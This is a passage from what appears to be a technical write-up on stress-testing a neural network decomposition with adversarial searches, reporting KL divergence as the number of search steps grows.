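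The evaluation also uses the same $r$ values for every text in a batch, which makes it harder for the search to exploit noise. Pieces that play no real part in an answer still add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. A search tailored to one text could keep the pieces whose noise pushes the output one way and remove the rest, which would change the output without revealing a real flaw in the decomposition.

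At the end of training, the divergence was 0.57 under the persistent search and 0.93 under the new one. The new search did more damage even though it had fewer values to adjust. This doesn't show that the persistent search was trapped, because training also altered only a random subset of the weight matrices at each step. The effect of a longer search is clearer:

| Steps in the new search | KL divergence |
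|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Every row uses the loss that training minimised. Even so, an evaluation that stopped at 20 steps would have missed most of the damage. Because of the noise, Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, but they expect that better searches during training could make the decomposition substantially more robust than this.
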